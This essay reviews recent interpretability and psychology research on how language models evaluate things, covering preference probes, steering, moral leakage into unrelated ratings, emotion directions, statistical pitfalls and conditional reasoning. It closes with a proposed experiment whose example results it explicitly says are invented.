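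*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between evaluation and description with ice cream, which a model could represent as good or as cold. One way to tell the two apart is to change the evaluation but not the item, which should change an evaluative signal but not a descriptive one. The reverse check is that a judgement of one quality, such as how grammatical a sentence is, should stay the same when only something irrelevant to it changes.

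### From choices to a direction

Gilg's team showed Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B two tasks at a time and had the models choose which to complete. The 6,000 tasks included ordinary chatbot requests, maths problems and harmful requests. From the choices, the researchers estimated each task's utility, a number for how strongly the model favours it. They used a Thurstonian model, which treats a task's appeal as varying around an average μ with standard deviation σ:

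P(i over j) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two tasks' averages are 1 apart and both standard deviations are 1, the model picks the one with the higher average about 76% of the time.

The researchers then trained a linear probe to predict these utilities from the activations at the marker that ends the user's message:

û = wᵀx + b

The activations are x, and the researchers call the learned weights w the preference vector. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When the researchers trained the probe on 13 topics and tested it on a fourteenth, the correlations were still 0.83 for Gemma and 0.87 for Qwen.

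A probe could do this by detecting features that cut across topics, such as harmfulness or tone. As a baseline, the team trained a second probe on a text encoder, a model that turns a passage into a list of numbers representing its content. This second probe did worse, especially on new topics. That is only weak evidence that the first probe detected evaluation rather than content, because the encoder was much smaller than either model and may have represented the content in less detail.

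### The same tasks under a different character

A better test changes what the model prefers. Gilg's team gave Gemma a prompt casting it as Damien Kross, a character who enjoys cruelty. They paired each of 500 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic, supplied answers that carried out the requests, and applied the probe at the end of each answer. The table shows the average score for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones.

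| Probe | Default assistant | Evil persona | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's preference vector | −4.52 | +1.15 | +5.67 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 | +2.22 |

Under the evil persona, the preference vector scored the harmful tasks higher, while the text encoder still scored them lower. The tasks and answers were the same in both conditions, so their content can't explain the reversal.

The rest of the context did change, because the persona prompt added a paragraph about enjoying other people's suffering. The encoder processed that paragraph too, and its gap shrank by more than two-thirds. When the prompt was instead an instruction to lie, the encoder's scores for true and false statements reversed. The encoder can clearly register such instructions, so its failure to reverse under the evil persona is more informative. But the reversal under the instruction to lie also means that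 a change of sign is not enough to prove evaluation.

The reversal was also limited to Gemma at the end of the supplied answer. The evil persona narrowed the gap without reversing it at the end of the user's message in Gemma and at both points in Qwen.

Smaller edits gave more consistent results. In one test, the prompt contained a ten-sentence biography in which only the last sentence varied, for example between being fascinated by TED talks on AI and finding them painfully dull. The researchers checked which of 50 tasks gained most in probe score between the two versions. The task about the relevant interest gained most in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen.

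This is good evidence that the signal depends on more than the task, but much weaker evidence of inference, because the edit also changes which words appear together. "Fascinated" next to "TED talks" could make the topic seem good by association alone. Another test has the same problem. The paper describes it as using statements such as "you adore cheese" and their negations, but the opposite statement it prints is "you hate cheese", which replaces a pleasant word with an unpleasant one. "You do not find cheese tedious" would have been more useful, since its only evaluative word is negative.

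The signal also carried over weakly between characters. The evil persona's utilities correlated with the default assistant's at −0.15, yet a probe trained on the default assistant predicted the persona's utilities with a correlation of +0.24. So the probe was doing more than predicting what the default assistant would like, but it accounted for only about 6% of the variation. When the researchers instead finetuned Qwen to be a sadist, the default assistant's probe predicted almost nothing about its preferences (−0.10). A signal that tracks preferences set by a prompt may therefore fail to track preferences stored in the weights, where a model's stereotypes would be.

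### Steering the choice

To test whether the vector affects choices, Gilg's team added it to Gemma's activations on one task's words and subtracted it on the other's. Across 150 task pairs, the probability that Gemma chose a given task rose from about 0.01 with the strongest steering against it to about 0.99 with the strongest steering towards it. The strongest steering was 6% of the typical size of the activations, and random directions of the same size had no effect.

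The result helps rule out the alternative explanation that the vector represents obedience to the persona prompt. If it did, adding it anywhere should have made the evil persona choose more harmful tasks. Instead, the model chose whichever task the researchers steered it towards, including harmless tasks that, according to the prompt, the character despised.

The steering results have limits. The researchers extended the steering range to 6% after seeing results from the same 150 pairs, so the near-perfect control at the extremes is exploratory. The same method produced no comparable effect in Qwen, even though Qwen's probe predicted choices better than Gemma's. Even within Gemma, the probe generalised best at layer 32, while steering worked best at layer 23 and had stopped working by the late layers.

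### When moral value leaks into other judgements

The preference vector changed when the evaluation changed. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) instead tested whether a judgement stays the same when only an irrelevant quality changes. They wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from donating a kidney to planning a massacre, and made four versions of each with progressively more grammatical errors. Another set of 68 sentences placed an object in the background of each action, such as a watch costing $25 or one costing thousands. The models rated the sentences from −10 to 10 for morality and for either grammar or the object's price.

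People's average ratings of morality and grammar were almost uncorrelated (0.05). But of the 31 models in the main comparison, 11 showed a significant correlation between morality and grammar, and 19 showed one between morality and price. Qwen2.5 7B gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to the error-free sentence "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult". It gave 9.29 to a sentence about spending a "retirement saving" on clean water, although that phrase is ungrammatical.

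The most capable models in the comparison, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, showed no significant leakage in either test. The leakage ran in only one direction, since bad grammar did not make an action seem less moral. Models' morality ratings nearly always matched people's at about 0.98.

Cho and colleagues then varied the prompt for the models that had shown leakage. The table counts those in which the correlation remained significant.

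| Prompt | Grammar | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 11 | 19 |
| With a definition of each quality | 6 | 5 |
| With example ratings | 10 | 16 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 0 | 4 |

Some of the price result may come from models misunderstanding the prompt. The original prompt asked them to "rate the sentence in terms of the value of the purchasable good", and a model could easily have rated the value of the action instead. OLMo 3.1 32B's correlation between morality and price, one of the strongest at 0.89, fell to 0.01 after the researchers added a one-sentence definition. The definition also told models to ignore moral connotations, so it did more than clarify the question. The grammar result is less likely to reflect a misunderstanding because the original prompt already told models to consider the number of errors.

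Grammar is also a better example of association than price, because a parent abandoning their children is no reason to think that the sentence reporting it contains a mistake. Price has at least a possible argument behind it, since a criminal's expensive watch might be a fake. The grammar leakage probably happens because "good" and "bad" link qualities that have no logical connection. Cho and colleagues suggest that models learn these links partly because people use "good" for deeds, sentences and objects alike.

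The effect of step-by-step reasoning fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Reasoning lets a model count the errors, and counting them would correct either a hasty inference or an association.

### Morality or mood

Immoral acts are unpleasant to read about, so the leak might come from general valence more than from morality. To test this, Cho and colleagues wrote morally neutral scenes ranging from a hot bath on a cold day to a rotting rat behind a cupboard. The pleasantness of these scenes correlated significantly with grammar ratings in only one of the 11 models and with price ratings in 8 of the 19. They conclude that moral content explains the grammar leak and that valence may contribute to the price leak in some models.

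I would not rule out valence for grammar on this evidence.

All 11 correlations were positive, between 0.04 and 0.29, but with 68 sentences a correlation must reach about 0.24 to be significant. The neutral scenes also probably covered a narrower range of valence, since a rotting rat is much less bad than a massacre, and that would weaken any correlation. In a more convincing test on Qwen2.5 7B, the researchers paired good deeds with unpleasant circumstances and bad deeds with pleasant ones, then adjusted statistically for the remaining valence. Morality still correlated with grammar at 0.30 and with price at 0.46.

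They also intervened on the moral direction d while models rated grammar and price, using

x′ = x − 2(d·x)d

Subtracting the moral component once would remove it, and subtracting it twice reverses it. In Qwen2.5 7B, reversing it raised the correlation between the model's price ratings and real prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. So the moral direction does affect price ratings, but the model simply adding morality to its price rating doesn't explain why the reversal helps. If the rating were price + k × morality, reversing the moral part would give price − k × morality, which is just as inaccurate because price and morality are unrelated in these sentences. Perhaps reversing the direction at one layer cancels moral information that enters at others. Removing the component once did not work reliably, and Cho and colleagues say they don't know why.

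The leakage also suggests that the preference vector may represent something broader than preference, such as a general "good" that covers truth, harmlessness and appeal. Gilg and colleagues trained the vector only on choices between tasks, but found that it also separated true statements from false ones, with a Cohen's d of about 1.9 in Gemma.

### Emotional words and emotional meaning

The same question about content arises in research on emotion in models. In *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Gilg and colleagues, the team had the model write stories involving different emotions and compared its average activations to find directions for 171 emotion concepts. Steering along these directions changed what the model wrote. The team calls the representations "functional emotions",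 referring to their effect on behaviour.

Venkatesh objects that this evidence is mainly correlational, does not identify which layers are responsible, and could reflect topic detection. The objection about correlation seems too strong, since steering is an intervention. The objection about topic detection is more serious, because a direction built from stories about grief may partly represent funerals.

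Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, raises the related problem that a supposed emotion circuit may only be detecting words such as "devastated" in the test passages. Keeman says every study claiming to find such circuits has this flaw, but *Do LLMs “Feel”?* (2025) seems to be an exception. It removed emotion words from the input texts and guided the model to express different emotions about those texts. Adjusting particular neurons and attention heads (the components that move information between words) made the model express the intended emotion 99.65% of the time. This is impressive control over tone, but a model can write an angry reply without evaluating anything as bad.

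Venkatesh controlled for topic by writing 100 sets of three messages. In one set, the user has been accepted to a PhD programme, been rejected from it, or just received an email about it. The valence score compares the model's probabilities for words such as "congratulations" and "wonderful" with those for words such as "okay", "noted" and "sorry". In three small models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, good news raised the score and bad news lowered it in 69% to 85% of the sets. This is stronger evidence against topic detection than the paper claims, because Venkatesh treats 50% as chance. Two independent coin flips would give the right pair of signs only 25% of the time, and a model that responded only to the topic would never do so.

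To find where the models process valence, Venkatesh used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another:

1. Run the model on the good or bad news and save its activations at every layer.
2. Run it on the neutral message, replacing one layer's activations with the saved ones.
3. Measure how much the valence score changes, then repeat for the other layers.

The effect of bad news typically peaked 14% to 27% of the way through the model, and the effect of good news at 53% to 66%. Venkatesh suggests that models detect bad news quickly from words like "rejected" but need more context to recognise good news.

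A simpler explanation may be how the peak was calculated. The paper defines it as the layer with the "maximum patch effect" without specifying how it treats negative changes. Bad news lowers the score, so if the calculation took the highest value instead of the largest change in either direction, it would have picked the layer where bad news lowered the score least. The steering results give some reason to worry about this. The good-news direction made nearly all of 50 neutral messages more positive, but the bad-news direction, taken from the early layers, had a weak effect in two models and the opposite of the expected effect in the third.

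Even if the depths are right, a signal that flips between good and bad news could still be detecting words, because "accepted" and "rejected" differ in valence as words. One of Venkatesh's examples suggests a better test. A biopsy that "came back positive" is bad news, and a contract that was "not renewed" is bad news without any unpleasant words. If the signal followed the news in a large set of messages like these, it would be tracking what they imply.

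### Causes and reasons

Patching and steering support different causal claims. Patching uses activations the model produced from real text, so it can show that information at a particular place in the model is enough to change the answer. But it copies everything stored there, including information unrelated to valence. Steering isolates one direction, but may push activations further along it than any ordinary text would. Removing or reversing a direction comes closer to testing whether the model normally relies on it, as long as the change leaves the rest of the model's processing intact.

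None of these methods shows that a signal is used in reasoning. Gemma may have compared the tasks' values, or the preference vector may have made one task's label more likely. As in the zone experiments, reversing the question would help distinguish these possibilities. For example, researchers could ask Gemma which task to hand to someone else.

One experiment by Gilg's team comes closer to the premise test. They gave Gemma long business documents, some containing an ethical problem, such as an executive tipping off a friend about a secret acquisition. Matching documents had a routine detail in place of the problem, and without steering, Gemma never raised a concern about these. When the researchers steered negatively on the routine detail, Gemma reported an ethical problem 49% of the time. When they steered on an unrelated passage of similar length instead, it did so 2% of the time.

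The added valence therefore changed both what Gemma claimed about the document and which option it picked. But the signal and the conclusion were both negative, so an association could have produced the same result. A stricter test would tell Gemma that the firm pays a bonus to anyone whose document contains a violation, then ask whether a bonus is due.

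## Where findings about people fail to carry over to models

Psychologists designed their tests around people, who react faster than they deliberate, differ from one another, and make predictable mistakes when reasoning with "if" statements. Language models are often unlike people in these respects, so a test that works well on people can measure something else in a model, or nothing.

### Limiting deliberation without a clock

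The IAT's time pressure leaves people little chance to correct a first reaction, but a word list in a prompt puts no such pressure on a model. The usual substitute is to stop the model from writing out its reasoning before it answers. Apsel and Jones report that allowing reasoning reduced implicit bias by up to 91% in some settings. But even without written reasoning, a model can still do a lot of computation before it produces its first word.

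Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, estimated how much reasoning models can do without writing out a chain of thought (CoT). When Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer maths problems immediately, it solved about half of those that take a person 3.5 minutes, and the length of problem models could solve at that rate had been doubling every nine months. The result may not extend to social judgement, but a person with three and a half minutes could easily notice what a list of Black and White labels was testing and decide to answer fairly. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found similar growth across a wider range of subjects, with doubling times between 246 and 387 days, though some of its questions test recall more than reasoning.

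Banning written reasoning doesn't hold the amount of computation constant, because a model does some computing on every word it reads. In an earlier post, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt put meaningless text, such as a string of numbers, before the point where Opus 4.5 had to answer. Its score on fairly easy competition problems rose from 45% to 51%. Two bias tests with prompts of different lengths may therefore allow different amounts of deliberation.

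Researchers could use meaningless filler to test whether a model corrects its own bias. If the bias shrinks as they add filler, the extra computation is probably helping the model correct itself. If the bias stays the same with no filler, a lot of filler and full written reasoning, there is less reason to think the model is correcting anything.

Another substitute is to read the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used probabilities to measure a model's confidence in an answer without leaving a record of that answer in the next prompt. A person who has rated a group seven out of ten will remember the rating when they take the next test, so researchers can't do the same with people.

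Kumaran's team found, however, that Gemma 3 12B was overconfident, and they had to divide its raw scores by 3.3 before converting them to probabilities. If the raw scores of two answers differ by 3.3, the favourite has a probability of 96% without this correction and 73% with it. Dividing every choice margin by the same number doesn't change their order within one model, but a margin of 2 in one model may represent a weaker preference than a margin of 1 in another. Most commercial models also don't supply the necessary probabilities, as Wang and Shi (2025) point out in *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance*.

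Measuring a model's output probabilities does not limit deliberation. If the model infers before its first word that the user expects a fair answer, it will give the fair answer a high probability. Neither substitute shows that a model's response is automatic in the way a person's fast key press may be.

### Sixty runs are not sixty people

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) counts 60 runs of each model as 60 "LLM-participants". Repeated runs are a reasonable way to estimate one model's average, and the paper checks how the precision of its estimates changes with the number of runs. But treating those runs as a sample of 60 individuals would be a mistake, like taking one patient's temperature 60 times to learn about other patients.

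*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that repeated answers from one model come from the same weights and training history, so counting them as separate people inflates the sample size and makes the results look too certain. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) calls this pseudoreplication, a term from biology for treating repeated measurements of one thing as if they came from many.

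Correlations carry over least well. If people with higher IAT scores make more biased hiring decisions, something lasting in each person may be affecting both. Separate runs of one model have no such lasting differences. If a researcher runs a word list 60 times and a hiring decision 60 times, all in separate conversations, then pairs them in order, the correlation should be about zero even if the association strongly affects the decision, because the pairing is arbitrary. Putting both tasks in one conversation, as Bai's team did with GPT-4, can produce a correlation, but that correlation comes from whatever made each conversation different from the others, including the finished word list.

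Some statistics also assume that a study's participants vary. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tried to reproduce the false consensus effect, people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their preferences. The "others" were more runs of the same model, which agreed with one another far more than people do. The model therefore seemed to underestimate agreement by 3.8 to 18.5 percentage points. Bose rightly treats this as a flaw in the measurement, since the model's estimates were sensible for a human population.

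Questionnaires have a related problem. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compared models with people on surveys about work. The typical model's answers to an item varied only about half as much as people's, and the models' answers to different items were too strongly correlated. The paper attributes the strong correlations to the smaller variation, but a narrower range normally weakens correlations. It seems more likely that a general tendency, such as portraying a good worker, pushed all the answers in the same direction.

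*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an earlier study in which three models took a standard personality test. The models tended to agree both with statements describing a trait and with statements describing its opposite. The usual measure of whether a test's items belong together could still be acceptable, even though the items did not group into the five traits they form in people.

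One alternative is to count each model as one individual, as *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) does. Models do differ in lasting ways, but there are few of them. According to *GYROval* (2026), a significance test on 11 to 20 models that should give a false alarm 5% of the time will really give one 8% to 12% of the time, and the standard advice is to have about 50. Running each model more often helps surprisingly little. The design effect, which measures how much a sample shrinks when its members resemble one another, is

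DEFF = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

where n is the number of answers from each model and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same model. With ten models, 100 answers from each and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 50.5. The 1,000 answers are worth about as much as 20 independent ones.

Experiments that compare averages carry over from people to models much better than correlations do. A researcher can randomly assign runs to two versions of a prompt and compare the average results, as long as the conclusion is limited to that model and, ideally, based on several wordings of the prompt.

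Researchers could also create individuals by finetuning 50 copies of a model, each on a different number of documents that link Belmor with dishonesty. They would then give each copy the word list and the choice of treasurer in separate conversations. A correlation across the copies would be informative, because their associations would really differ and the researchers would have assigned the differences. The documents would have to avoid the subject of hiring, or they might teach the decision directly.

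### What people and models take "if" to mean

Kurdi and Dunham's study of conditionals compared the implicit attitudes of people who drew an invalid conclusion with those of people who didn't. The same comparison can be made only with a model that draws the invalid conclusion some of the time.

Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared 25 models with 313 people in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. At least 25 people answered each item in each language, to match the number of models. In one item, Mary had said, "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get 50€", the lawn has not been mowed, and participants had to say whether Paul got the money. In strict logic, he could have got €50 without mowing the lawn. But people usually understand such an offer as "only if", and they answered "no" more than 88%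 of the time.

Other sentences work differently. If Mary says, "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven", the pizza is presumably there whether or not John is hungry. Linguists call this a biscuit conditional, after a classic example about biscuits. When people were told that John was not hungry, they still said there was pizza 57% of the time. In both cases, people added something to the literal meaning, but what they added depended on the sentence.

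Most of the models applied one rule throughout. Twelve, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, used the strict logical definition. Eight treated every "if" as "if and only if". Llama 3.3 70B, one of the eight, gave the expected answer to 35 of the 36 ordinary conditionals with a false first half, but to only 6 of the 36 biscuit conditionals. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected answer to 4 and 1, respectively. The language made little difference, and models trained to reason did no better than the rest.

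Morosi and colleagues conclude that models are good at literal meaning and bad at pragmatics, the part of meaning that depends on context and the speaker's intentions. Their scoring overstates the weakness in pragmatics. An answer counted as correct if it matched the reading the researchers expected, so a model could be marked wrong for treating it as unknown whether Paul got paid. The researchers also sorted people's answers into true, false and undetermined, but models' answers only into true and false, although strict logic requires "undetermined". The wording of the question, "Based on what Mary says, is it true that...?", also sounds like a logic exercise. A model might interpret the same offer quite differently if a user asked whether Paul could now afford a €40 jumper.

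The uniformity is still a serious problem for anyone copying the human study. Denying the antecedent leads to the conclusion that Paul did not get the money. A model that sticks to strict logic almost never draws this conclusion, so there are almost no mistakes for its valence to follow. A model that reads "if" as "only if" draws it nearly every time, so there are hardly any runs without it for comparison. Comparing the twelve models with the eight wouldn't solve this, because the two groups differ in much more than how they read "if".

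Other studies do find variation. Wang and Shi asked whether a conclusion followed from two statements about everyday activities, such as Jane watching a show and John reading a book. The table shows the accuracy of people and three models, where 1 is perfect.

| Inference | People | Llama 3 70B | Gemini 1.5 Pro | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens (valid) | 0.901 | 0.773 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
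| Denying the antecedent (invalid) | 0.411 | 0.788 | 0.638 | 1.000 |
| Affirming the consequent (invalid) | 0.225 | 0.661 | 0.991 | 1.000 |

Gemini denied the antecedent about a third of the time. It gave its most probable answer to each question once, so its answers varied between questions but not between runs, which is not the variation the human study requires. o1 never made either mistake, and current models are stronger than o1.

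Llama's scores are the average probability it assigned to the correct answer, so they can vary even if its final answer never does. Scores on fallacies also need to be checked against scores on valid inferences. Mistral's 8x7B model scored 0.813 on denying the antecedent, a fallacy, but only 0.023 on modus tollens, the valid step from "if A then B" and "not B" to "not A". It may have tended to answer "no" to questions of this kind, whether or not the inference was valid.

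*Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found many more mistakes by using harder problems. In a problem of this kind, either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. Sally has a king. Does Mary have an ace? About 60% of people say yes, but Sally could have a king even if the second alternative is the true one. According to the theory behind the study, people keep several possibilities in mind and drop some too early when new information seems to match another.

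The researchers generated 383 problems that this theory predicts people will get wrong and gave them to 38 models. The models averaged about 41% correct, and those that ranked higher in a public comparison of chatbots did no better. However, the higher-ranked models' errors were somewhat more likely to be the ones predicted for people (a correlation of 0.36). Models can therefore make human-like errors even if many of them treat a simple "if" mechanically.

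Reversing the order of the premises prevented many of these errors, with a significant effect in 27 of the 38 models. It prevented 65% of them in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though some of those answers might have changed on a second attempt anyway. Reversal could be very useful for separating inference from co-occurrence, because the two orders contain the same words and have the same logical consequences but can lead a model to different conclusions. If the model's evaluation of Mary changed along with its conclusion, the pairings could hardly be the cause, unless the model was affected by which words came last.

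A simpler approach is to tell the model how to read "if". In one condition, the instructions could say that Mary pays only for mowing, and in the other, that she pays for several chores. This would let researchers control when the model draws the conclusion.

### GPT-4o changes its mind about Putin

In induced compliance experiments, people write an essay against their own view, and their reported attitudes then tend to move towards the position they argued for. The traditional explanation is cognitive dissonance, discomfort at a conflict between what people think and what they have done. According to the theory, attitudes should move more when people feel they chose to write the essay, because they can't blame anyone else for it.

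In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or one about the normal distribution as a control. They then told it that an unrelated task was coming, asked it to ignore the essay and give its "true perceptions", and had it rate Putin on four questions. In the first study, with 50 conversations for each kind of essay, the ratings shifted strongly toward the position the model had argued.

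The second study had 900 conversations. In half of them, the researchers told GPT-4o which essay to write. In the other half, they said it could choose freely but that one kind of essay would be more useful to them. The table shows how far the average rating moved from the matching control group, in standard deviations of all the ratings.

| Essay | Ordered to write it | Apparently free to choose |
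|---|---|---|
| For Putin | +0.95 | +1.24 |
| Against Putin | −0.81 | −1.09 |

Apparent choice made the shift about a third larger in both directions. To check that GPT-4o hadn't just written better essays when it could choose, the researchers had Claude 3.5 rate their quality and how positive they were about Putin. Adjusting for these ratings did not remove the effect of choice.

Cohen's d doesn't allow a fair comparison between GPT-4o and people, because it divides by the variation between participants. Lehr and colleagues point out that the effects are far larger than in people, with d above 2 for the essay in favour of Putin, but their participants were conversations with one model. If GPT-4o's ratings varied half as much as people's, the same shift in points would produce twice the d. The conversations were also not fully independent. In pilot work, the researchers noticed that GPT-4o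 rated Putin lower on some days and accounts than on others, so they ran the first study in sets of three conversations, one for each kind of essay, on the same account and day.

The human finding is also less secure than it used to be. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* describes an experiment with nearly 4,900 people at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Most participants were students who wrote in favour of higher tuition fees, some by choice and some on instruction. Writing the essay changed their attitudes, but having a choice made no difference, so GPT-4o reproduced the textbook result better than these participants did.

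### Imitation, carry-over or consistency

This mismatch suggests that GPT-4o might have been imitating published research. Its training text surely contained many descriptions of dissonance experiments, and most of them would include the finding that choice matters.

Bose shows how strong such imitation can be. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, people often agreed with a group that gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B never conformed when the prompt presented the task as routine, but it conformed 83% of the time when the prompt named the experiment. It sometimes stated the correct length and then gave the group's answer. With invented symbols instead of lines, it still conformed 39% of the time when the prompt named the experiment, so it was not just repeating a memorised example.

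But Lehr's prompts did not name dissonance, and in Bose's experiment the effect disappeared without the name. An effect's fame isn't enough to produce imitation either, since the same model showed no sign of the sunk cost effect (people's reluctance to abandon a project they have already spent money on), whether or not the prompt named it. Imitation may explain the Putin result, but nobody has shown that GPT-4o recognised the experiment. Replacing Putin with an invented politician and the essay with some other task would make it harder to recognise. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) give another reason to vary the materials in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. They found that slight rewordings that greatly changed the meaning could make models' answers differ from people's.

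Carry-over from the context is a simpler explanation for the basic shift. A page of praise for Putin makes further praise more likely, even if the user asks the model to ignore it. *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* (Cummins, Elson and Hussey, 2025) reports three repeats of Lehr's first study, with some conditions in which the user supplied the essay instead of the model. The ratings still moved towards the essay, even though the model hadn't written it and so had no action of its own to justify.

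This is convincing about the basic shift, but Cummins and colleagues did not repeat the second study, so their experiments don't explain why choice made the shift larger. Lehr's team had argued that carry-over couldn't explain the larger shift, because text in the context should have the same effect however the model came to write it. That doesn't follow, because "You can freely choose" is also text in the context, and a model could learn from ordinary writing that people who volunteer to praise a politician usually like that politician more than people who are ordered to. In their *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues say they had described mimicry all along and that new data invalidate the criticism.

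Models may still have a real consistency mechanism, and the best evidence for one comes from a geography task. Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then gave it advice that supposedly came from another model and let it answer again. It changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the prompt hid its first answer and 13.1% when the prompt showed it. The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another model.

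Authorship did matter here, and carry-over doesn't easily explain why, because the same letter was in the context each time. The result may differ from the Putin study's because an essay contains a lot of praise or criticism that can influence a rating whoever wrote it, while "b" conveys almost nothing except that the model chose it. But Gemma also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted its answer, compared with advice that agreed, so a tendency to stick to its answers doesn't fully explain its behavior. Sticking to a factual answer also differs from changing an attitude to fit an essay.

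Researchers could test these explanations on a model by using the same essay, word for word, in every condition. They could tell the model that either it or the user had written the essay, and that the writer had done so either by choice or on orders. If choice increased the shift only when the model was told it was the writer, that would favour a consistency mechanism. If choice mattered just as much when the user was named as the writer, the model would more likely be drawing a general conclusion from someone having volunteered.

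## A conditional-inference test for language models, worked through

Psychologists have plenty of data on whether people's evaluations follow pairings or what the pairings imply. *How do explicit and implicit evaluations shift?* (2023) pools 660 effect sizes from 23,255 adults. Nobody appears to have published a comparable experiment on a language model that holds the pairings fixed, varies the logic, and measures both a stated rating and an association score. The design here is therefore a proposal, and its results are invented. It borrows the two-step trials of *Sensitivity of implicit evaluations to accurate and erroneous propositional inferences*, in which people read a conditional and then saw whether its condition held. The proposed version replaces "if" with "if and only if".

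### One rule, three cards

The model first reads about a village where half the people are honest and half are deceitful. Every villager has a card on the front door, and blue and grey cards are equally common. The model then reads a passage about one villager: "Velbin is honest if and only if the card on Velbin's door is blue. The card is blue."

In the other two versions, the last sentence is "The card is grey" or "The card is face down". All three passages put "Velbin" next to "honest" equally often, but they have different implications. The number L records the difference:

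- **L = +1:** the card is blue, so Velbin is honest.
- **L = 0:** the card is face down, so the question stays open.
- **L = −1:** the card is grey, so Velbin is not honest.

For half of the names, the rule uses "deceitful" instead of "honest". The grey card negates the trait without using the word "not", so a model can't reach the right evaluation just by weakening whatever word follows a negation.

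To get the stated rating, the researcher then asks the model how favourably it regards Velbin on a scale from 1 to 7. The association score comes from a word association test, in which the model writes either "Velbin" or the name of another villager beside each of ten pleasant and ten unpleasant words. The passage mentions the other villager as often as Velbin but says only that this person is left-handed.

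Each measurement needs its own conversation, or the model may repeat its earlier answers. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* took a similar precaution in one of its studies. It let models see their earlier ratings but not their earlier gambles, so that the models wouldn't settle into choosing one way.

The word list should also avoid the topic of honesty. Oldenhof and colleagues found a higher correlation between their two measures (0.67) when they named the language varieties and ethnic backgrounds in the word association prompt than when they left these labels out. Their direct questions already included the labels, and they suggest that the tasks had partly become more alike. If both measures here were about honesty, they might agree for the same reason.

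### Separating the pairing from the inference

Let D be how far the model's evaluation of Velbin moves toward the paired trait from the baseline it gives after reading only about the village. D is positive when the evaluation rises if the rule contains "honest", and when it falls if the rule contains "deceitful". A general tendency to be nice about everyone therefore cancels out across the two halves.

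The model for the results is

D = c + pL

where c is the co-occurrence effect and p is the inference effect. With equal numbers of names for each card, the best estimates are

c = (D₊₁ + D₀ + D₋₁) / 3

p = (D₊₁ − D₋₁) / 2

Suppose the results look like this:

| Measure | Blue card | Face down | Grey card | c | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated rating | 1.0 | 0.1 | −0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Association score | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

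The stated ratings mostly follow the cards, while the association scores mostly follow the pairing and hardly depend on what the card implied. The two measures have different units, so the 0.9 and the 0.1 are not directly comparable, but the ratio of p to c is 9 in the first row and 0.2 in the second.

The difference is clearest in two villagers who are both honest. The rule for Velbin is "honest if and only if the card is blue", and the card is blue. The rule for Drosk is "deceitful if and only if the card is blue", and the card is grey. In these invented results, the model rates both favourably, with Velbin 1.0 points above the baseline and Drosk 0.8. On the word list, Velbin scores 0.6 towards pleasant words and Drosk scores 0.4 towards unpleasant ones. The gap between them on each measure is 2c, because both are implied to be honest and only the word paired with each name differs.

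An estimate of p = 0.1 might be due to chance. If there are 40 names for each card and the association scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error of p is 0.4/√80, or about 0.045, and the 95% interval is about 0.01 to 0.19. The sample size is the number of names, not the number of times one name is run.

The formula also assumes that the face-down result lies halfway between the other two, which the researcher should check before reporting c and p. Suppose the ratings are 1.0, 0.1 and 0.1, meaning the model responded to the blue card and treated the grey one as if it were face down. The formula would still give c = 0.4 and p = 0.45, which wrongly suggests a mixture of pairing and inference.

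### Why a plain "if" is not enough

With the rule "If the card is blue, Velbin is honest", a grey card settles nothing, but some readers will still deny the antecedent and conclude that Velbin is not honest. If q is the share of cases in which the model draws that conclusion, the grey card gives

D = c − qp

With c = 0.4, p = 0.8 and q = 0.5, D is 0. The model has both an association and an inference, but they cancel, so D is the same as for a model that learned nothing.

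The value of q also varies widely between models. Many of the models Morosi and colleagues tested either kept to the strict logical meaning of "if" or always treated it as "if and only if". With the same c and p, the first kind of model would give D = 0.4 and the second D = −0.4. A researcher comparing them might conclude that one uses associations and the other uses reasoning, when they differ only in how they interpret "if".

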